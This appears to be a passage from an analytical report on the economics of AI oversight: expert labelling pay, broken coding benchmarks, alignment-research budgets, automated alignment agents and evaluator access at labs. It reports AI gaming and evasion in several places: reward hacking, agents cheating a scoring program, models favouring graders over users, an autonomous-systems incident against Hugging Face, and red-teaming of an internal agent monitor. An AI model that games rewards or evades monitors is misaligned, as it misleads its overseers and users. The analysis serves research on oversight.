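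Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same theory to the model itself. Training favours the qualities that the reward covers, so the model puts too little effort into the others. They argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent can use, because tools interact in pairs. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality to check, there are 55 qualities with ten tools and 820 with forty. Enough budget to evaluate five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with ten tools and 24% with forty.

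The work is probably less difficult than the count suggests, since a good reviewer can notice many kinds of failure in one reading and most pairs of tools may not matter much. But the count is still a reason to think the need for careful judgement could grow as automated training grows, whether or not laboratories pay for it.

### A test for crowding out

AI labels crowd out human judgement if making them cheaper or better, with nothing else changed, leads a laboratory to use fewer hours of careful human review than it otherwise would have. They complement human judgement if the laboratory uses more hours, probably with people moving from rating answers to auditing AI judges.

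One way to test whether AI judges replace human review or raise demand for it is to compare two similar fields within one laboratory, where a capable judge becomes available for one before the other. Total spending can't answer the question, because laboratories' budgets are growing so fast that spending on people could rise even if AI judges were replacing human review. Suppose careful human review takes 10,000 hours a year in each field. A year after the judge arrives, the hours have risen to 12,000 in the field that has it and 20,000 in the field that doesn't. If the two fields would otherwise have grown equally, the judge replaced 8,000 hours of human review, even though review increased in both. If the hours had instead risen to 25,000 in the field with the judge, it would have raised demand for human review by 5,000 hours.

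Laboratories probably introduce judges first where human review matters least, which would bias the comparison. Assigning the judge to projects at random would avoid this. The test should record hourly pay, since experts are scarce in some fields and higher demand may raise their wages before it raises their hours. It should also include planted errors, because time a reviewer spends approving whatever the AI suggests is still recorded as human oversight.

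## What people are still paid to judge

Outsiders can't run that test without the laboratories' records, but job advertisements, leaked instructions and workers' accounts from the labelling trade show which judgements developers still pay people to make. Expert work has grown quickly. People without special training still give quick ratings, but that work has become more rushed and sometimes worse paid. Most of the expert work that reporters have described aims to make models more capable, and little of it checks whether they are safe.

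### From crowds to experts

Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, recalled in an interview for 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) that in the days of Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, people sorted spam and marked stop signs in pictures for self-driving cars. RLHF then created the job of picking the best of several answers. Mercor now recruits PhDs from MIT and Harvard and mathematics olympiad medallists, who write out solutions and decide how to score them. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) reports that Scale also moved from mass labelling to contractors with doctorates or nursing degrees.

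The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a feature in The Verge and New York magazine, which also appeared in Chinese on 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). The feature attributes the change to the limits of quick ratings, which produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable for much real work. Software can test whether code runs, but nobody had an equivalent test for financial analysis or advertising copy, so the laboratories paid professionals to write such tests.

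That work has split into several jobs. Some people write rubrics, and others grade them. Some use a rubric to judge a chatbot's answers, while others write the ideal answer, known as a golden output, that a rubric describes. Others explain each step towards the ideal answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Laboratories sometimes want rubrics only for problems that the model can't yet solve, so workers also invent "stumpers", requests that make it fail.

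虎嗅网 reports that experts write rubrics with 40 or 50 criteria for some tasks, and more than 100 for a few. UniPat, a Chinese data company, has published a set of 3,213 medical, financial and legal cases with about 22 criteria each, or roughly 70,000 in all. A judge model applies the criteria to every answer in a training run, so an hour spent writing them, whether carefully or carelessly, can affect thousands of scores.

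The evidence that generalist work has shrunk is weaker than the evidence that expert work has grown. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), so most participants are still not experts. Futurism reports that in the best-known cut, in 2025, Mercor suddenly dismissed thousands of data labellers and then hired them back for a similar project. AI Productivity, a less reliable source, reports that the original project was Musen, with roughly 5,000 people, and that the new one paid less per hour but allowed more hours. If so, Mercor paid less per hour for the same work and didn't replace it with AI labels.

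Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models in Portuguese for Mercor, found that the model no longer needed her corrections after about a week, according to Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026). Her account suggests that models can replace workers on a narrow task, but it doesn't show whether Mercor then had more or less work for people like her on other tasks.

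### What the work pays

Advertised pay now varies enormously. *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (Goldman, 2024) describes the criticism OpenAI faced for using outsourced Kenyan workers, who earned less than $2 an hour, to make ChatGPT less toxic. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400. Project Stagecraft, in which freelancers write tasks for OpenAI based on their own occupations, falls between these extremes. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT on everything* (2026) describes the project using leaked documents and an interview with a contractor.

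| Work | Hourly pay | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making ChatGPT less toxic, Kenya | under $2 | around 2022 | Goldman |
| Comparing short replies | $21 (median) | 2023 | Dubois and colleagues |
| Writing occupational tasks for OpenAI | at least $50 | March 2026 | Business Insider |
| Software engineering | up to $120 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physics | $170 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
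| Civil rights law | up to $400 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |

Some work pays more. Handshake, the job platform that runs Stagecraft, advertises up to $500 an hour for some experts, and the top of the market is $1,000 an hour, according to the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Mercor pays poets $150 an hour, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*.

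The table compares different people doing different jobs, so it isn't evidence that anyone got a raise. Workers who describe one kind of job over time often report falling pay. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed about Mercor said that as projects went on, the requirements grew while the pay and the time allowed shrank.

Hourly rates are also a poor guide to earnings. Human Resources Director cites a New York Times report that Mercor pays more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, which is 2 hours and 40 minutes of work at $50 an hour, or 20 minutes at $400. Many contractors probably work part-time by choice, but others spend much of the day waiting for tasks.

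An attorney's hour at $400 costs as much as 1,333 of the 30-cent comparisons in *AlpacaFarm*. Paying that much makes sense for a developer only if the attorney produces something reusable, such as a rubric, or catches an error that cheaper reviewers would miss. It doesn't make sense for judging which of two chatbot replies reads better.

### A rubric project, from contract to delivery

Dzieza's feature mainly follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist who had moved into content marketing and lost work to AI. She applied to Mercor through a video interview with an AI called Melvin. A few weeks later, the company offered her a job that required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

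The project already had several hundred people in a Slack channel. Each of them invented a request a user might make, wrote an ideal answer, and listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal. A task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". Katya enjoyed the work, but the project was paused two days after she started and cancelled within days.

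Her next job was the older kind of labelling. She judged whether a chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone in conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. The offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, and the introductory call was 45 minutes after she signed. When new tasks appeared, everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes a passage in which workers on one such project asked how long the tasks would last so they would know whether they could sleep.

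A third project resembled the first, but Katya also had to stump the model in the same amount of time, for $8 an hour less. Another project cut a retail specialist's time limit per task from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. At a constant hourly rate, that reduces the cost of a task by 56%. It also changed what the client received, because the specialist switched off her monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to make her request harder for them. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded like AI and rewrite it if it did.

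Chris, a television writer, responded to the same pressure by working unpaid. He turned off the timer while he read instructions so that his recorded time stayed within the limit. He had sometimes seen colleagues mention in Slack that a difficult task had run over, then found them gone the next day. This hurts quality, and a manager watching the clock might never notice, because the people who report that a task is ambiguous or too big for its time limit are most at risk of dismissal, and unpaid hours make the limit look reasonable. An estimate of the cost of careful judgement based on Mercor's time records would therefore be too low.

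Secrecy affects judgement too. Contracts forbid workers to identify the client even to colleagues, and workers often have to guess what a project is for. One man who marked the start and end of speech in recorded conversations, to the millisecond, thought he was probably helping a chatbot take turns in conversation. Workers may not need to know a project's purpose to mark exact timestamps, but they often do for a rubric, because the seriousness of an omission depends on whether the answer will go to a student, a customer or a nurse.

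The last stage is review. Handshake reviews material for Stagecraft twice, once with an expert in the occupation, and OpenAI then reviews it a third time. This is a serious investment in quality, but reviewers can't easily recover what the writer never considered, particularly if they face time limits too. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among US data workers' complaints.

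### Borrowed answers and broken tests

Vendors promise that people do the expert work they sell. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do this work. Some of these projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. One worker said that people used AI "all the time" and that managers let them go for it all the time. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule. The number of dismissals and the share of contaminated work are unknown.

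Reviewers who check contractors' work for AI use have to rely on judgement. Their instructions forbid AI detectors, which are unreliable, and any use of AI in their own work, including Grammarly. They look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion, so contractors have to work fast enough to keep their place but not so fast that they look dishonest. Reviewers must not tell a contractor why they are suspicious, since that would help people hide their AI use.

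Undisclosed AI use harms some labels more than others. A chatbot's draft may be good enough if a developer only wants a plausible example. But if the developer wants human labels to measure the bias of an AI judge, as in prediction-powered inference, a chatbot's answer is unsuitable because it may share the judge's mistakes, which the correction would then miss.

Another contractor told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst, but doubted that it made much difference with hundreds of other people rating. This is probably right when several people vote on each comparison. Suppose ordinary raters pick the better answer 74% of the time and one rater in twenty deliberately reverses their choice. A majority of three would still be right about 80% of the time, compared with 83% without sabotage. A rubric usually lacks this protection because one person writes it and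 a judge model applies it everywhere.

Honest, careful experts also make mistakes that are hard to find. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a test of whether models can fix real bugs. Three engineers examined each task independently, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

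At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found material problems in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the instructions didn't mention, such as the name of a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions didn't request. A further 5.1% had other problems.

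The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model had trouble with them. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, because the other 362 weren't audited. Three independent expert reviews had let these 82 tasks through. The original reviewers probably had a harder job than the auditors, because a test that rejects correct solutions is easier to spot once a model has produced correct solutions that fail it. OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because leading models could reproduce some of the published fixes from memory.

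OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models pass 80.3%, so if 30% are broken, at least 10 points of that score must come from broken tasks. Some of these have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass.

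The second audit also shows how people and models can share this work. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The researcher and agents judged 200 tasks to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 to be. Checking only the flagged tasks took the engineers 1,430 reviews instead of the 3,655 needed for the full set, but it meant that nobody looked for faults the filter had missed.

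Engineers most often differed from the agents over tests that were too weak. They chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. At least on this measure, experienced people still noticed weak tests that the agents tended to overlook. Training a model on such tasks would reward unfinished work.

Buyers have started to check the data they buy. According to 虎嗅网, Chinese developers now calculate the return on data and run ablations, training a model with and without a dataset to compare the results. Some have blacklisted vendors whose data turned out to be a mess. The article also reports rumours that experts have put their names to synthetic data, but gives no evidence of how often this happens.

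### How much of the work concerns safety

People have judged the safety of chatbots since the trade began, and this was most of the Kenyan workers' job. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used internal documents to uncover a current example, in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the replies. Part of their task is clearly alignment work, because it aims to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users or agree with them) and to stop it from presenting itself as human. Several lawsuits claim that an overly sycophantic OpenAI model contributed to users' suicides. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

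Elsewhere, safety judgements are mixed into general rating jobs. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer who rated Google's AI products, also had to flag violent and sexually explicit material, which her job description had not mentioned. She had ten minutes per task and dozens of tasks a day. Another Google rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15 to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. A journalist interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* checks AI-generated videos for inappropriate content as well as visual glitches. These people oversee AI output, but the Google raters, at least, have too little time to do it carefully.

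Most of the documented expert projects have a different purpose. Handshake's guide for Stagecraft describes the aim as mapping economically relevant tasks and evaluating the model's capabilities. For a related effort, OpenAI asked contractors to turn long pieces of work from their own jobs into tasks so it could measure how well models performed them, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. OpenAI chose the occupations for its GDPval benchmark by starting with the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. That is a sensible way to find valuable skills, but dangerous behaviour need not be concentrated in those industries.

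Stagecraft has employed 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers, several times the hundreds on Lily. But two leaked projects are too few to establish a ratio for the industry, and Cox doesn't report what share of their time Lily's contractors spend on sycophancy. The reporting on these projects gives no headcount, hours or budget for human red-teaming, labelling against safety policies, or expert grading of dangerous answers, so any percentage for safety's share of expert labelling would be a guess.

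The boundary isn't always clear, either. OpenAI uses coding evaluations in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, so the engineers who found broken tests also gave it better information for safety decisions. Handshake tells contractors in its manual that their work helps models respond "ethically" as well as accurately. A rubric for a medical answer can penalise recommending a dangerous dose.

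But an expert who raises a model's score in finance is not necessarily checking its honesty. Suppose a rubric for a financial analysis has 22 equally weighted criteria, and one requires the model to admit that a figure is missing from the accounts. A model that invents the figure but meets every other criterion passes 21, or 95%. A model that admits the gap but fails two criteria for layout passes 20, or 91%. Training would favour the invention, even though the expert included a criterion for honesty. One remedy is to give no reward to an attempt that fails the honesty criterion, as the Beam developers do when their integrity judge finds cheating.

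The same expert could do the oversight. An attorney is well placed to notice an invented precedent, and an hour-long review of each of 1,000 transcripts would cost $400,000 at the top advertised rate. That is about a tenth of what Mercor reportedly pays its contractors in a day. A large developer can easily afford this, so if developers aren't buying such reviews, their priorities probably explain it more than the cost does.

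Ablations could make that choice more lopsided. A dataset that improves financial modelling raises a benchmark score, but one that makes a model admit uncertainty may leave the score unchanged or lower it slightly. Buyers can use ablations to identify bad vendors, but unless they also measure honesty, the same ablations will make good oversight data look worthless.

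## Who can pay for alignment research

A large developer could easily pay $400,000 to have 1,000 transcripts reviewed, but most university groups could not. Much other alignment research costs far less. The research a group can afford depends on whether its method mainly uses chips, tokens or people's time. Outside groups cannot do some research at any price, because it needs models that only their developers have.

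### What three budgets buy

Interpretability researchers look inside a network to work out how it produces its answers. Anyone can do this with open-weight models, whose weights are free to download, so the main costs are chips and staff. In experiments that train small models with different rewards or data, most of the money goes to sampling. Researchers who test a commercial model through paid access pay for tokens, and those who study human oversight pay for experts' time. Post-training at frontier scale requires all of these, plus an unreleased model to work on.

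The table prices an H100-hour at $2.49, RunPod's rate in April 2026, and an hour of an experienced safety researcher's time at $150, the rate paid in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It assumes a commercial model costs $10 per million tokens. The price of the small training run is based on the $1,700 run in *DEEPRUBRIC*, and the frontier row uses the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model.

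| Research | Unit | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability on open weights | one researcher with eight chips | 1 week | 11 weeks | 2 years |
| Small-model training | one reinforcement learning run | 5 | 58 | 588 |
| Tests through paid access | one agent attempt of 130,000 tokens | 7,700 | 77,000 | 770,000 |
| Studies of human oversight | one expert hour | 67 | 667 | 6,667 |
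| Frontier-scale post-training | share of Xiaomi's run | 0.4% | 4% | 38% |

In the interpretability row, a week of work costs $6,000 for the researcher and about $3,350 for the chips. Halving chip prices would make the money last only 22% longer. Replacing the researcher with a doctoral student at a hypothetical $40 an hour would make it last nearly twice as long, which is one reason universities can compete in this field.

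Training experiments have a minimum size because reinforcement learning results vary from run to run. A fair comparison of two rewards might need three runs of each, which would cost $10,200, slightly more than a $10,000 budget.

Paid access to a model can buy a lot of evidence about rare behaviour. If a researcher runs n independent attempts and never sees the behaviour, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. With $10,000, the researcher could rule out rates above roughly 1 in 2,600 at that confidence level, and with $1 million, rates above roughly 1 in 260,000. The limit applies only to the situations tested, and only if the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

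Money buys the least data when it is spent on experts' time. In *TASTE*, 90 hours of researchers' time produced 92 usable comparisons, so $10,000 would buy about 68. An accuracy measured on 68 comparisons has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which falls to about 4 points with $100,000 and just over 1 with $1 million.

Even $1 million would pay for less than half of Xiaomi's final run, and for none of the programme behind it.

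Groups that train only occasionally can also use a managed fine-tuning service, which runs the chips and charges by the token. Training a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. An H100 at 30% utilisation would process about 25 million tokens an hour, at a cost of 10 cents per million. If a service charged a hypothetical 40 cents per million, renting chips would be cheaper only for a group that kept them busy more than a quarter of the time. Many academic projects train for a few days and then spend weeks on analysis, so they could easily fall below that level.

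### Academic chips and grants

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed academic AI researchers in April 2024 about the computing they could use for a single project. The typical researcher had four GPUs for days at a time. Most relied on machines their institution owned, and very few used cloud computing. Between 70% and 80% used GPUs for work such as fine-tuning, running models and training small ones, while 17% pretrained models with fewer than a billion parameters.

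Training the *DEEPRUBRIC* agent with reinforcement learning took about 750 chip-hours, or roughly eight days on four H100s. A single run is feasible for a group with four H100s, though many academics had older or smaller GPUs. Six runs for a proper comparison would take more than six weeks, and a mistake in the first would add another week.

GPUs are also spread unevenly, which an average doesn't show. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) covered language processing researchers at universities and companies, who had about 11,200 GPUs in total. Fifteen respondents, or 6.6%, had 85.6% of them, about 640 each, while 87.8% of respondents shared 9.7%, or five to six each. Researchers at small companies had some of the fewest GPUs but reported the least trouble running experiments. They may have chosen questions that suited their hardware. If so, asking researchers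 whether they have enough GPUs will understate the shortage, because their answers won't reflect projects they never considered.

Both surveys predate reasoning models, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, Slack channels and word of mouth. The surveys are better evidence of how unequal access was than of what academics have now.

Low-rank fine-tuning lets a group train larger models on the same chips. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix:

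**new weights = W + B × A**

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The main saving is in memory. With Adam, the usual training algorithm, full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, which is more than the 80 gigabytes on one H100. When only A and B are trained, the frozen weights take 14 gigabytes and the trainable part adds little.

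The method does much less to shorten reinforcement learning, because the model still has to generate every sample. It removes about a third of the arithmetic in a gradient update, since the trainer no longer has to compute a change for every original weight. But updates took only 23% of the time in Gao and colleagues' mathematics runs, so it would shorten each step by less than 8%.

Grants can pay for more chips. The UK AI Security Institute reports that *The Alignment Project*, a global fund launched in 2025, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The fund can also provide cloud computing and credits for commercial models. The average grant of about £450,000, or roughly $600,000 at $1.33 to the pound, would pay for one researcher at $150 an hour and eight chips for a little over a year. Researchers can also apply for chip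 time through other public schemes, including the US National AI Research Resource and Britain's AI Research Resource.

The Alignment Project funded about one in 13 applications. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. In February 2026 the UK government said a second round would follow. But according to the fund's current website, applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A research group can't hire people for several years on such uncertain funding.

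Some of the money comes from the companies whose models the researchers study. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are among the other backers. Having several governments in the coalition gives some protection against influence by any one company, but less against a fall in funding if the companies lose interest.

### AI researchers at $4 an hour

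Chen and colleagues suggest that part of this work could become much cheaper. They gave AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, the job of inventing training methods for ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The models they tried to fix were small and open, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

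1. The agent reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far, then proposes a new one.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it has seen any results.
3. A second model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip.
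5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for the other agents to read.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

**share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)**

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero, so agents couldn't score well by fixing only one narrow version of the problem. The program also rejected methods that significantly damaged general ability.

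For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method improved the model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. It also reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all of the longer conversations that Petri, an auditing tool, used to provoke it.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

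The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored attempts, which favours lucky scores. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero and passed the ability check, so the agents had very little to beat. A researcher who could run 150 experiments would probably do much better but would also be expensive, and that cost is the part of the comparison that matters most for budgets.

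An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents cost $960 for 48 hours. If each keeps a chip the whole time, the chips add about $600 at the H100 price (an H200 usually costs a little more). One search over one failure costs roughly $1,600, before scoring and monitoring. One untested idea from a human researcher takes eight hours and costs $1,200. For not much more, a university group could get about 150 tested ideas, using only slightly more chips than the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' study had. Chen and colleagues have released their code and benchmarks, so other groups don't have to rebuild the system.

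Money still matters, even at $1,600 a search. With $10 million, a rich laboratory could pay for more than 6,000 searches, so it could attack far more failures, and with agents that outsiders can't use. The low price also depends on each training run taking half an hour on one chip. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when agents work for days. If testing each method took 64 chips for a day, each test would cost about $3,800, and 150 of them about $570,000. The cost of running the agents would then be a negligible part of the total, and whoever had the most chips would have the advantage again.

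However, more searching may not help much without good tests. When agents optimised against only one benchmark, the results did not generalise. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. The most valuable human contribution may therefore be to decide what to measure and to build benchmarks that are hard to game. This work needs experts but few chips, so academics could do it well.

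Somebody also has to check the agents for cheating. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a winning method. Monitoring was fairly easy because the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and methods were judged by benchmark scores.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried about research without such benchmarks. They argue that alignment includes important tasks that are vague and hard to supervise, and that automated work on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a model they had failed to align. This could happen even if no agent tried to sabotage the research.

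Preventing this requires human review. If an expert spent an hour on each of 150 methods, the review would cost $22,500, about 23 times as much as the agents. Reviewing only the winning method would cost $150, but the expert might then miss a flaw in how the agents reached it. Models can't yet take over much of this work, since they were close to chance at judging research proposals in *TASTE*. Automated research therefore widens access to work on failures with good benchmarks, but for other failures it gives the same scarce reviewers more to do.

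### Whether small-model results carry over

Cheap research on small models is useful only if its results hold for the models people worry about. Chen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that they do. They applied the winning methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement remained for every failure. If training cost grows in proportion to model size, repeating a half-hour run on a model 4.7 times as large costs about $6 in chip time, so researchers who study small models have little excuse to leave out such a check.

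Even so, 4.7 times the largest of their small models is only about 33 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also ran week-long searches on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and the agents reduced all ten failures together. Because these were new searches, they are evidence that the search procedure works on larger models, but not that a method found on a small model will work on a large one.

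The same is true of their most striking experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 datasets in about 60 hours. Training on the best one brought the model to 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That dataset contained about 2,400 examples, while Tülu 3 used about 300,000 preference pairs.

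If that result held more widely, the final data for alignment could cost far less. But the audit covered only the ten failures that the agent was trying to fix, and nobody tested whether the improvement survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The early version had also already been trained on some alignment data. An outside group couldn't have run the experiment, because Anthropic doesn't release unfinished versions of Claude.

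The opposing view is that the worst failures arise only in frontier systems, or in the way a company uses them. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a nonprofit-style evaluator of deceptive AI behaviour, points to an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before a finished model existed, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo adds that a misaligned model could do serious harm while a company is using it internally. The harm would depend partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which are absent when a small open model runs on a university's computer.

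Reinforcement learning can also create behaviour that a small or lightly trained model doesn't have. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models came to favour what a grader would reward over what users asked for as training went on. Researchers who start from a small model with little reinforcement learning might never see this. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it is seeking the access that it says is necessary, but the Hugging Face incident is a concrete example and not just a prediction.

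The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different failures. Sycophancy shows up clearly in a model with 2 billion parameters, and a method that reduces it there has a good chance of helping a larger model. Covertly sabotaging a company's monitoring takes abilities that the small model lacks, so researchers can't measure that behavior or train it away there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has a gap for failures that are too minor in weaker models to have benchmarks.

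Groups with $10,000 can compare many methods for failures that small models already have, then repeat the best on one or two larger open models. Work on failures that appear late in frontier training should start from records of that training, because a $1 million imitation of a frontier run may not have the same problem.

### Getting permission

Researchers can't simply buy access to those records as they can buy chips. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. At $150 an hour, three weeks of work costs $18,000, but a university with a million dollars could not have bought the same result without an agreement with Anthropic.

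Anthropic is one of two companies that have recently given more outsiders access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, with company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to remove sensitive information.

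That exception has turned out to be large. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the group's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and which conclusions it affected, but readers have to trust METR about what the removed evidence showed.

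OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo and two other groups. Transluce studies how models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability. The table lists the terms as the evaluators described them or as Mowshowitz (2026) quoted them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Scale | What it can examine | Main limit |
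|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | six people for four months | selected models, unfinished versions, training data and monitoring records | needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what employees say |
| METR | two assessments planned | samples, unfinished versions and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | first assessment covers one run |
| Transluce | six weeks | a handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected alignment tests | can't publish results on internal-only models |
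| Goodfire | not stated | models' internal workings during training | works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

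Mowshowitz seems right that the evaluators are well chosen and the programme is worth having, but that it falls short of Altman's promise. METR's assignment is especially valuable because METR can search the records of a huge reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own monitors missed. No outside group could recreate that run with any plausible grant. At $150 an hour, Apollo's six people would cost about $600,000 for the four months, roughly the size of an average Alignment Project grant.

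Transluce's terms show how access differs from permission to publish. Its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public report can cover only released models. The full version will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the worst behaviour occurs in the internal model, the committee will learn of it, but other researchers won't be able to study it.

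Evaluators are hard to fund without compromising their independence. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI pays for the computing and equipment. This protects Transluce's independence, but only groups with other funding can take part on these terms. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company and the consulting firm Accenture each said they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation. That averages at least $200 million a year each, several times what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Until there is, the best-funded evaluators may be those with the closest business ties to the companies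 they assess.

### What laboratories set aside for safety

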